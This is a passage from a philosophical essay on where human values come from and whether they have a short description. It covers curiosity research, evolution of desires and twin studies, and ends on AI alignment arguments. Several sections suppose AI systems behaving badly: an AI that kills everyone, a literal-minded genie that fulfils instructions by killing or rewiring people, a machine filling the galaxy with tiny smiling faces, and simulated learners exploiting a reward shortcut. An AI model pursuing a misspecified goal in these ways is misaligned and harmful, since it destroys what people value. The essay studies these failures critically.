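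In a later study, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments that each contained a noisy but learnable sequence of events. People stayed longer where they were learning faster. When they left, their choice of where to go next was influenced by both how much progress they expected and how novel a new environment looked. Novelty attracts people separately from learning progress, but the formula rewards it only if it leads to learning.

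Researchers also disagree about what learning progress is. The review *The Curious U* notes that the theory has no agreed mechanism, and that several procedures could count as following progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that both improvements and declines in performance should count, so that suddenly getting worse at something would also attract attention. They think new experiments are needed to decide between the interpretations.

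Other psychologists think people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. According to *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, the effort people expect to make doesn't affect how curious they are. This seems to conflict with Schmidhuber's view that an observer gets bored when other things take less effort to learn, although he could answer that effort changes what people do about their curiosity and not the curiosity itself.

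None of these findings explains why the nurse cares about number theory, when she could probably make faster progress with the monsters. The players had no reason to care about any family's diet, which made the game a clean test of learning progress but left out the question of which subjects are worth learning about. If people turned out to follow the formula exactly, we would know what motivates them, but they could still spend their lives learning trivial things.

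### Hurka's measure of knowledge

Three years after Schmidhuber's first design, the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed a different measure of the worth of knowledge in *Perfectionism* (1993). He holds that the human good consists in developing capacities central to human nature, including the capacity to understand the world. On his account, more general knowledge is better. Generality includes extent, meaning how many objects, places and times a truth covers, and explanatory depth, meaning how many of a person's other pieces of knowledge it explains.

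The law of gravity applies to every pair of bodies in the universe at all times, while the number of grains of sand on a beach applies only to that beach, and only until the next tide. A simplified rule in the spirit of Hurka's shows how depth adds to this. Each truth a person knows scores one point, plus one for every other truth she knows that it explains. If the nurse knows that apples fall, that the Moon orbits the Earth, that the tides rise twice a day and that Halley's comet returns, she has 4 points. Counting the sand would bring her to 5. Learning the law of gravity instead, and seeing how it explains the other four facts, would add 5 points and bring her to 9.

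The extra points come from the connections between the facts, so the whole is worth more than its separate parts. This is an organic unity of the kind Moore described, and it follows a short rule.

Hurka's measure resembles Schmidhuber's, because a law that explains many facts also makes them shorter to store. But compression progress counts knowledge only as it is gained, so once the nurse has fully understood a theorem, the theorem adds nothing more. Hurka's measure values having knowledge, so it counts the theorem for as long as she knows it. This fits better with how people talk about knowledge, since they don't usually think a physicist's understanding of gravity becomes worthless once she has finished learning it.

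The encrypted zeros are a harder case for Hurka. A single key explains a million bits, so counting explained facts would rank it far above the law of gravity for someone who had memorised the stream. Hurka can answer that the key has very little extent, since it covers one device during one afternoon. That answer works only if extent has much more weight than the number of facts explained, and someone has to decide how much more.

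Counting truths is also a problem, because anyone who knows that a beach has a billion grains of sand can deduce that it has more than one, more than two, and so on, which makes a billion truths. Hurka's measure must therefore count what a truth explains and ignore what only follows from it, but philosophers don't agree on how to define explanation. A truth's extent isn't enough to establish its worth either, because "Everything is identical to itself" covers the whole universe but explains almost nothing.

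More seriously, some of the knowledge people value most is particular. A mother's knowledge that her son is frightened of his teacher covers one boy for one school year. It may explain why he has stomach aches on Mondays, but on Hurka's measure it would score well below a general law about the digestion of beetles. Hurka could say that her love for her son is what matters here, and he can count that separately. This seems right about some cases, but people also want to know how their own grandparents lived, or what happened in a particular war, and not only as evidence for a general law. Hurka's proposal is plausible as a measure of scientific understanding, but it was never a measure of everything, and it gives no way to compare the worth of understanding with that of an evening with a sick friend.

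### Energy and entropy

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by how much energy they use. The first type uses about as much as humanity did then, the second uses the output of its star, and the third uses the output of its galaxy. Kardashev wanted to work out which civilisations astronomers could detect, and didn't claim that the third type was better than the first.

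The effective accelerationists, a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI and other technology to advance faster, come much closer to that claim. Their founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), is by two writers who used the names Beff Jezos and bayeslord. The first is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. They start from *free energy*, the energy that is available to do work, and *entropy*, which rises as energy spreads out and becomes useless. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

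1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself in ways that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are products of this tendency.
3. The universe is therefore biased towards larger and more intelligent civilisations that use more energy.
4. So people should help this process along, and follow what the text calls the "will of the universe".

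The first step draws on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter behaves when something outside drives it. How far his results explain the origin of life is uncertain, and applying them to markets is more speculative still. But the main difficulty is the last step, which would not follow even if the physics were beyond doubt, because a tendency can lead somewhere bad. If the universe also tended to destroy its civilisations, nobody would think that a reason to help destroy them. Moore made the same objection in 1903 to Herbert Spencer, who had treated the direction of evolution as a guide to what is good.

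Entropy gives strange results as a measure of value. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and turns the rest into heat. If a lifeless planet in the same orbit reflected no sunlight, it would produce about 30% more entropy than the Earth does. The accelerationists can reply that an intelligent civilisation would eventually produce much more by surrounding the Sun with solar panels, but an empty shell of black metal would produce about as much.

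Their text also describes a civilisation as converting free energy into utility. This suggests the more sensible view that energy matters because people need it to make whatever else they want, including hospitals and number theory textbooks. That view is plausible, but it makes energy an instrumental good, so we would still need to know what the utility consists of before we could say whether one civilisation was better than another.

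### Wolfram's question

Stephen Wolfram, a British-American physicist and computer scientist, has argued for decades that complicated computation is everywhere. One of his favourite examples is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With a suitable starting pattern, it can run any program that a laptop can. Wolfram's *principle of computational equivalence* is the conjecture that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. He applies it to the weather and the turbulence in a stream as well as the human brain.

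In November 2024 Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed the dangers of AI at length on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI would probably kill everyone. Wolfram asked why that would be a loss on any scale larger than our own. He said computation would go on after us, and if it was as sophisticated as ours, he didn't see why human minds would matter more.

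Yudkowsky based his answer on what human beings value. He wants the future to contain beings, not necessarily human, who are conscious, enjoy themselves and care about each other. He didn't claim that physics makes such a future preferable, or that every possible mind would prefer it. He relied on the fixed standard from his earlier essays.

Wolfram's point is an effective objection to the view that human minds matter because they are such sophisticated computers, since a stream is equally sophisticated if his principle is true. But the principle also makes computational sophistication useless as a measure of value, because almost everything would get the same score. That measure would give no reason to prefer a world of AIs to a world of people, or either to a world of running water.

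The principle also covers only what systems can compute, and systems that can compute the same things may be computing very different ones. Rule 110 could in theory simulate the nurse's brain, but a row of cells that isn't running that simulation contains no nurse and, as far as anyone knows, no joy. So Wolfram had shown only that any value human minds have must come from something more specific than computation, and they could still be more valuable than other processes.

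Yudkowsky showed that someone can answer Wolfram consistently without finding a quantity in physics that picks out people. He didn't show that beings with other values would be mistaken, and on his own view they needn't be. A realist such as Parfit would instead have told Wolfram that the agony of a conscious being is bad no matter who is asking, and that a stream feels no agony.

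## How evolution and upbringing made people value life and joy, from 1998

Yudkowsky told Wolfram that he wants the future to contain beings who enjoy themselves. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, published evidence that enjoying a thing and wanting it depend on different brain systems. Many researchers had thought that *dopamine*, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other, produces the pleasure of food and drugs. Berridge and Robinson argued that it produces the wanting instead.

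### Liking and wanting

A rat that eats a lot of sugar may enjoy it very much or only want it very much. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that the amount eaten can't separate these, because the rat has to approach the food and choose to eat it, so its motivation affects the result. Researchers therefore put a taste directly into the rat's mouth and record its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine, and human infants react similarly.

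Berridge and Robinson destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but they still licked their lips at sugar as much as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike a new taste when illness followed it. Later experiments changed the brain in other ways:

| What researchers do | Effect on wanting | Effect on facial signs of liking |
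|---|---|---|
| Destroy nearly all the dopamine | Rats stop seeking food | None |
| Raise dopamine | Rats run faster to sweet food and work harder for it | No reliable change |
| Inject opioid drugs into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain | Rats eat far more | Rats show more liking |

The second row comes from the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* and the third from *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*. Researchers have since found several small "hotspots" where such drugs increase liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) adds another, and Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026) report one in mice in *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*. The circuits for wanting are much larger and harder to disrupt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) suggests this may be why intense pleasures are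 rarer than intense desires.

These experiments show that an animal can want something more without liking it more. That is evidence against the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure, but not against hedonism as a theory of what is good. A hedonist can say that a person gains nothing of value by getting a drug she craves but no longer enjoys. Her case is a bigger problem for a theory like Perry's, on which any interest gives its object value, because it implies that her craving makes the drug valuable.

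It is less clear how much a rat's face reveals about joy. Infants born without most of their forebrain make the same faces at sweet tastes, and many scientists doubt that these infants feel anything. Berridge and Robinson accept that the reaction can occur without conscious pleasure, so the experiments locate something that normally accompanies enjoyment rather than enjoyment itself. Wanting and liking may also be less separate in other pleasures. In 2019, Laura Ferreri and colleagues found that volunteers enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine and less after taking one that blocks it. So the finding about sugar may not apply to the retired nurse's delight in a proof.

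Play is closer to what people usually mean by joy. In 2019 Annika Reinhold and colleagues taught six young rats to play hide-and-seek with a human, with tickling and rough play as the only reward. All six learned to seek and five learned to hide. They made the high-pitched calls that rats make when tickled, and some ran off to hide again after the researcher found them, which postponed the tickling. In 2023 Natalie Gloveli and colleagues reported that cells in the periaqueductal grey, a structure in the midbrain, fire strongly during play and tickling, and that inhibiting this area reduced both play and the calls. This suggests that the capacity for play is much older than human culture. But rats can't report whether they enjoy playing, and the calls might express anticipation as much as enjoyment.

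### Three things called valuing life

The nurse looks both ways before she crosses the road, spent forty years keeping strangers alive, and hopes there will still be people in a thousand years. People might call all of this valuing life, but a person can have any one of these concerns without the others. A coward may fear death and care little about anyone else. Supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who choose not to have children, may care a great deal about people alive today and still want humanity to end.

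In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler devised a way to isolate the third concern. He asks readers to suppose that they will live a long life and die peacefully, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. Scheffler thinks most people would still be deeply distressed, and that much of what they now do would seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to continue work that would take decades to help anyone.

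Part of that distress is about the people the asteroid would kill. To exclude those deaths, Scheffler borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more people are born. If this would still make much of what we do seem pointless, then we care about the existence of people not yet born whom we will never meet. Scheffler concludes that in some respects their existence matters more to us than our own survival, because everyone knows they will die and most people still find plenty worth doing.

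Scheffler is predicting how people would react, and other philosophers have predicted differently. Harry Frankfurt replied that listening to music or talking to friends would be as worthwhile as before. The nurse could carry on with number theory if she studies it only to understand it, but if she hopes to add something to mathematics, she would lose her future readers. People know that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and few find this discouraging. So they seem to want humanity to last a long time after them, but not necessarily forever.

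Survey evidence suggests that people do have this concern, but that it doesn't come readily to mind. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction would be worse, but not uniquely bad. More of them thought it uniquely bad when the researchers told them the future would otherwise be extremely good.

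### From copying genes to wanting sugar

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why human beings want so many different things, given that the process that produced them selects for only one. His argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favours a gene only according to how many copies of it reach later generations. Strength, cleverness and even survival matter only as means to this.
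2. For most of the history of life, no brain could represent that aim or work out how to achieve it. An animal can't reason that fat eaten in autumn will keep it alive to mate in spring.
3. Selection therefore produced brains that reward events which usually led to more offspring and came soon enough after an action for the animal to learn from them, such as tasting something sweet.
4. When our ancestors became able to plan, they used this ability to get the things that already rewarded them. Adding planning to the existing rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them with a single desire to reproduce.
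5. Human beings therefore want many things for their own sake, and go on wanting them when they no longer lead to more offspring.

Yudkowsky argues that an animal wouldn't need a separate desire for food to avoid starving. An animal that wanted only descendants would eat if it knew that starving animals have none, and it would explore if it knew that explorers usually find something useful. Such a creature is possible in principle, but it would need to know a great deal about biology, and nobody had the concept of natural selection until the nineteenth century. Selection also can't redesign a brain from scratch.

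The argument explains the taste for sugar well. Sweetness was a good sign of calories in ripe fruit, and newborns respond to it before they could have learned its benefits. People now pay for sweeteners with almost no calories, which they would have no reason to do if they wanted sweetness only for energy.

Contraception supports the last step. Most couples who use it want sex, and often each other's company, without wanting a child, whereas people who wanted to spread their genes would avoid it. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, adds that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible should donate to sperm banks as often as he can, and few men want to. Many people do want children, but usually to raise and love them, which is why some are happy to adopt.

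Music is harder to explain. Yudkowsky lists listening to Bach on a CD among the pleasures that once went with reproductive success, but he doesn't say how music helped anyone to reproduce. Bostrom discusses the idea that art and dance are costly signals, like a peacock's tail, which attract mates and allies because only someone healthy and clever can spare the effort to do them well. Steven Pinker suggested in 1997 that music is instead a by-product, which pleases us because it stimulates abilities that evolved for language and other purposes. Others think it helped parents to soothe infants or groups to act together. The general argument is only that some link to reproduction produced our rewards. Music gives it little support, because all of these accounts would fit it.

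Yudkowsky writes that one aim "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", but the argument shows only that there is more than one desire. A hedonist could accept nearly all of it and say that selection gave us a single final desire, for pleasure, and attached it to many triggers. Joy would then have many causes but still be the only thing people want for its own sake. The separation of wanting from liking is evidence against this reply, as is Sidgwick's example of a man who prefers a painful truth to a comfortable fiction.

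### Simulated learners

According to the second and third steps, the best reward for a learner with limited knowledge may differ from the result that selection favours. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and gradually repeats those that bring it reward. They gave each program a *fitness* score, which stands in for the number of its offspring. The program never learned this score and pursued only its reward.

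In their first experiment, the learner moves around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one each time it eats, and drinking adds nothing. But it can't eat while it is thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again soon after each drink. The corners containing food and water differ from one lifetime to the next, so no fixed route would work. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

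| State of the learner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The learner is hungry almost all the time, so the first two rows matter most. They penalise thirst slightly, by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, learners kept drinking and ate too little.

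In a second experiment, the food was inside two boxes that the learner had to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly rewarding whether or not it held food, so the learner spent that time opening empty boxes. When the food appeared, it could already open them, while learners rewarded only for eating still had to learn how.

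The largest difference came in a follow-up. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put a learner in a grid with three dead-end corridors and hid a worm at the end of one. Each time the learner ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The learner couldn't see worms from a distance and had no memory of which corridors it had just checked. Over a lifetime of 10,000 steps, it ate this many on average:

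| What the learner found rewarding | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating a little, and doing what it hadn't done recently a lot | 408.7 |

The learner that valued only eating did worse than one that valued nothing, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before and got stuck. Valuing novelty, which has no direct connection with food, made up for the learner's poor memory.

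The best reward was expected to do at least as well as the fitness-based one, because Singh and colleagues included the fitness-based reward in their search. The informative result is the size of the gap. They also cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that for someone who fully understood the world, wanting as many descendants as possible would work better than wanting food and sex. So ignorance makes the substitute rewards useful, as Yudkowsky says in his second step.

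The simulations are better evidence that the argument is logically sound than that it describes what happened in human evolution. Singh and colleagues chose which features a reward could respond to, so the searches could find a taste for novelty only because novelty was one of those features. They also tested the possible rewards one by one instead of letting them evolve. Each simulated world produced only one or two extra desires, far fewer than people have.

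They also didn't test the last step, in which rewards lead learners astray when the world changes. Metoyer (2026) did something close to this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, which searched for innate drives that helped programs solve puzzles with keys and doors. The drives rewarded seeing a new view, picking something up, putting it down and opening or closing things. The best set also helped on a puzzle not used in the search, though learners solved it in only 4 of 20 runs. With a reward that Metoyer designed by hand, using events specific to that puzzle, learners solved it in all 20.

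Metoyer then added an action that satisfied all the drives at once and did nothing else. Programs with the same drives had to learn one of the original puzzles from scratch. Their success rate during training averaged 83% without the new action. With it, the average was 14%, lower than for programs with no innate drives. The action resembles a calorie-free sweetener, which gives the reward without the benefit. But unlike people born into a world of cheap sugar, the programs had no culture or foresight to restrain them.

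### Feelings as stand-ins for selection

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) starts from *autopoiesis*, the process by which an organism continually produces its own parts, rather than from how genes spread. A cell must take in food and expel waste or it will die. Conditions that help this process continue are therefore good for the organism, and conditions that threaten it are bad. This offers an answer to Wolfram's comparison between a mind and a stream, because a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, while a stream that dries up does nothing to refill itself.

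Heylighen takes his account of feelings from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called them *vicarious selectors*. If an animal eats poisonous berries and dies, natural selection has removed it. A bitter taste stands in for that selection by making the animal spit the berries out before they kill it. Later selectors can stand in for earlier ones in the same way. Pain makes you pull back from a thorn bush, and imagining the pain stops you from stepping into it. Many selectors operate at once, each for a different part of life, and Heylighen says that nothing in an organism combines them into one total.

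Heylighen therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that feelings are substitutes for something else and that there are many of them, but they disagree about how reliable the substitutes are. Heylighen admits that an animal may occasionally eat a sweet but poisonous fruit, but says that selection will "ruthlessly weed out" organisms that make such mistakes systematically. Yudkowsky's examples are systematic mistakes that billions of people make, if the standard is gene copying.

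Both can be right about different periods. Over thousands of generations in a stable environment, selection should correct a reward that keeps misleading animals. But the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stopped changing, people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to contraception. Until then, our desires are poorly matched to our surroundings. Heylighen's account is therefore more convincing about thirst and pain, which still mostly serve their original functions, than about what people want in a modern city.

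They also differ about what the substitutes are for. Heylighen includes reproduction in the process that organisms maintain, but survival and reproduction can conflict. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies within weeks. Gene copying explains this easily, but self-maintenance explains it only if the salmon is maintaining something larger than itself.

Self-maintenance can't replace natural selection as an explanation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that theories that derive reward from the body's need to stay within safe limits still rely on evolution to explain where those limits are. Heylighen also accepts a role for selection, so his account is best read as an addition to Yudkowsky's. It explains why anything can be good or bad *for* an animal, which gene copying alone doesn't. Street's question is whether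 it follows that the animal's feelings track any independent truth about value.

### Twins and upbringing

Evolution can explain why people in general like sweetness, but not why the nurse loves proofs and her brother loves football. The main evidence about how genes affect differences between people comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they value achievement, genes probably contribute.

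*Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences. The simplest estimate is

$$h^2 = 2(r_I - r_F)$$

where *r_I* is the correlation between identical twins and *r_F* the correlation between fraternal twins. Suppose the correlations for valuing achievement are 0.45 and 0.25. Heritability is then 0.40. The identical twins' correlation exceeds that by 0.05, which estimates the effect of growing up in the same home. The remaining 0.55 comes from experiences that the twins didn't share, and from errors of measurement.

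In 1992 Lauren Keller and colleagues studied what people value in a job, such as achievement or security, in 23 identical and 20 fraternal pairs who had grown up apart. Genes accounted for about 40% of the differences on average. The sample was small, but separated twins make it unlikely that a shared home explains the similarity. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been when growing up:

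| Source of differences | While growing up | As adults |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 12% | 44% |
| Shared home | 56% | 18% |
| Everything else, including error | 32% | 38% |

The men described their childhoods from memory, which may have affected the first column. Still, the pattern suggests that parents strongly influence what children value while they live at home, and that much of this influence later fades.

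Twin studies measure what causes differences between people, so they don't show that adult values are 40% genetic and 60% learned. Almost everyone has two hands because of their genes, but the heritability of having two hands is close to zero, since most people with one hand lost the other in an accident. Twin studies likewise can't detect the genetic basis of a desire that everybody has, such as the desire to avoid agony. Nor can they detect the influence of a culture that all the twins share. If every child in Minnesota learned to value independence to the same degree, a twin study there would find no effect of upbringing on that value. Twin studies therefore can't show where a society's most widely shared values come from, and those are the values Yudkowsky and Heylighen want to explain.

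### What people learn to value

An older theory, from the American psychologist Clark Hull, gave learning a much larger role. Hull held that animals start with a few bodily needs, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and that other things become rewarding when they repeatedly occur as those needs are met. If a teacher's praise came with warmth and safety, the nurse might have learned to like praise, and then the proofs that earned it.

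Some values probably form this way, but curiosity doesn't seem to be one of them. Singh and colleagues review the evidence. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles for no reward. Babies explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. A learned reward usually loses its attraction if food stops following it, but exploration stays attractive. So the nurse's curiosity is probably innate in some general form, and she learned to direct it at prime numbers.

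Learning can even reverse an innate reaction. Chilli burns the mouth, and young children reject it. In 1980, Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller described how children in a Mexican village came to like it over several years of eating small amounts with their families. By adulthood, the people they studied enjoyed the burn itself.

The enjoyment of music also seems to come from both evolution and upbringing. Samuel Mehr and colleagues reported in 2019 that music appears in every society whose records they examined, so the capacity for it is probably part of human nature. But Josh McDermott and colleagues found in 2016 that the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon, rate harsh chords just as pleasant as the smooth ones that Western listeners prefer. Yudkowsky's argument may explain why people enjoy music, but a taste for Bach also depends on a particular musical tradition.

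Values also vary less between cultures than this might suggest. Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared how people in more than fifty countries ranked ten broad values. Almost everywhere, people ranked the welfare of those close to them, independent thought, and everyone's welfare near the top, and power near the bottom. Pleasure came in the middle, which counts against the view that people consciously aim at it above everything else.

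Biology is one explanation for this agreement. Schwartz and Bardi also point to the needs of societies. Every group has to get its members to cooperate, and a group that taught its children to value power above kindness would have trouble doing so. Most of their respondents were teachers and students, whose schooling may have made them more alike than their neighbours are. People who share a broad value can also disagree about what it requires. For example, two people can both put the welfare of those close to them first and disagree about whether a daughter should choose her own husband.

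### Own lives, other lives and humanity

Evolution explains the desire to survive more clearly than it explains other values, but even this desire may be partly learned. Babies are born with protective reflexes such as blinking, but most children are about five or older before they understand that death is permanent. Supporters of *shard theory*, which some AI researchers proposed in 2022, argue that genes can't directly encode a fear of death, because they would have to specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will represent the idea of death. They think genes supply simple rewards and punishments, such as the taste of sugar and pain, and the growing brain develops more abstract values by experiencing them.

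An evolutionary psychologist can reply that genes plainly build hands, even though nobody understands in detail how they do that either. Selection needs only a developmental process that reliably produces people who avoid death, and that process can rely on experiences every child has. This seems right, but it is compatible with much of shard theory, which is a claim about how the process works. Neither side has the evidence to say how much of an adult's fear of death is built in and how much comes from learning what death is.

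The biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection can favour caring about other people's lives. A gene that makes someone help a relative tends to spread when

$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and *r* measures how likely the relative is to carry the same gene. For a full sister *r* is one half, so helping her pays if it gains her more than twice what it costs. For a cousin *r* is one eighth. This predicts strong love for children and siblings and weaker concern for distant relatives, which is roughly what people show.

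The nurse's patients were strangers, so their relatedness to her, *r*, was close to zero. Selection can also favor helping people who may later help you, and earning a reputation for kindness. These explain part of her concern, but not why she stayed late, unseen by anyone else, with a dying man who could never return the help. Yudkowsky's argument could explain this. If selection gave her a response to suffering faces rather than a calculation of *r*, she would respond whenever she saw one. That is plausible, and it would also explain why people love adopted children and pets. But many people have this feeling, and her training and the example of older nurses probably did as much to make nursing her career.

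Natural selection explains Scheffler's case least well. It doesn't preserve a trait because the trait is good for the species. If some people gave up having children to protect humanity's distant future, their genes would become rarer, even if everyone's descendants benefited. Wanting humanity to continue is therefore unlikely to be an adaptation in its own right. People may be extending their love for their children to later generations. The desire may also depend on belonging to something that outlasts its members, such as a religion, a nation or mathematics. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by testing whether people without children care less about Scheffler's infertile world, and whether people who belong to a long tradition care more.

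## The thesis that human values have no short description, from 2007

In November 2007 Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about an imaginary machine that restarts time until a chosen outcome happens. A man whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to get her as far from the building as possible. The gas main explodes and throws her body across the street. If he adds that she must be alive, she may survive but never wake up. Each correction adds something he already cared about but hadn't thought to say. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it covers everything the wisher values.

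The *complexity of value* is the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so they can't be stated as a short rule. Yudkowsky defended it in blog essays until 2009 and again in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He thought an AI could be given good values, but only if it learned human values in detail.

### What the thesis claims

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky edited, gives the most exact version of the thesis. Suppose someone has to write down an AI's goals in full, and the AI can't consult human beings afterwards. The thesis is that no goals with a short description would lead the AI to achieve an acceptable share of the value it could.

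Arbital limits the thesis to methods that people could use. With unlimited running time, a tiny program might simulate evolution repeatedly, create a hundred billion intelligent species, and pick out one that resembles humanity. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so that program could strictly be a short description of human values. The entry excludes it because nobody has the computing power and because the discarded species would consist of beings who matter. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the thesis isn't purely a claim about Kolmogorov complexity.

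The thesis also assumes what philosophers of AI call the *orthogonality thesis*, that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If every sufficiently intelligent being came to pursue what is good, nobody would need to write down what that is. But one can accept orthogonality and still reject the complexity thesis. Sidgwick, for example, could have said that an AI might pursue anything, but that the right goal for it can be stated in one line.

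### The argument from many values

Yudkowsky never set out his whole case in one place. Put together from his essays and the Arbital entry, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People value many things for their own sake, such as those on Frankena's list, and evolution and upbringing did not derive these values from a single principle.
2. If someone says that one of these things matters only as a means to another, there is usually a more effective means that leaves it out.
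3. So the things people value don't all reduce to one of them.
4. The words for these things are short only for readers who already share human concepts. Telling a real friendship from an imitation takes many further facts, which don't follow from one another.
5. Nobody has found a short rule that yields all these facts, and the rules people have proposed rank terrible outcomes highly.
6. So there is probably no such rule.

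Arbital uses freedom and happiness to illustrate the search for a more effective means. Giving the retired nurse a little more freedom would probably make her happier. A machine designed only to maximize happiness, and able to rearrange matter in any way, would instead make a large number of brains and set them all to maximum happiness. If that outcome seems to lack something, then people didn't want freedom only for the happiness it brings, though the nurse's case can make it look that way.

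This resembles Moore's isolation test and has the same weakness. A committed hedonist can look at the brains and say nothing is missing.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, support the claim about terrible outcomes with a story about a genie. The genie is unstoppably powerful, takes every instruction literally, and will enforce whatever moral principles you give it throughout the universe. They consider several principles:

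| Instruction | What the genie might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, all repeating one moment |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground |
| Never harm a human being | Get stuck when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone |

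These failures show that the rules in the table leave out things people care about. They are weaker evidence that the correct rule is long, since astronomers also went through many failed theories of the planets before Newton found a law that fits on one line.

Arbital's answer is that reasoning about facts has a simple core and value doesn't. The core is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence, which is why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could discover general relativity. If value had a similar core, people who judge everyday cases well should also be able to work out unusual ones. But philosophers who agree about ordinary kindness still disagree about whether a vast number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a small number of excellent ones. That is some evidence for the thesis, although there might be a simple core that they haven't found yet.

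Arbital also argues that very few 1,000-byte strings have a description even slightly shorter than the string itself. As with rankings of outcomes, this argument gives us little reason to think human values lack a short description, because human values aren't chosen at random.

Muehlhauser and Helm add evidence from psychology. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other. Few of the men noticed. Those who missed the swap readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some praised a woman's smile when the woman they had chosen looked solemn. This is good evidence that people can't reliably report what they want or why. It doesn't show that their wants are complex, since someone could follow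 a very short rule without knowing it.

### Hibbard's smiling faces

If nobody can write down what people value, a machine might learn it from examples. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. More powerful machines would then have this recogniser built in and would be rewarded when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a machine able to do that would recognise expressions better than any human, and that tiny pictures would not fool it.

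Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that this confuses telling two things apart with treating them differently. Suppose the training examples are photographs of smiling people, which the designers label "yes", and of frowns, cats and boats, which they label "no". The rules "a person smiling" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every label, because the examples include no microscopic faces to tell them apart. A highly intelligent machine could see exactly how a picture differs from a person and still have a goal that either would satisfy.

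An enormous number of rules fit the examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule labels each image "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. However many examples the machine is given, how it sorts most images depends on its existing bias toward some rules over others.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about an army program that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the program had learned to detect clouds. He admits he couldn't trace the story. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a version with the weather reversed, which suggests that the story is at least partly a legend.

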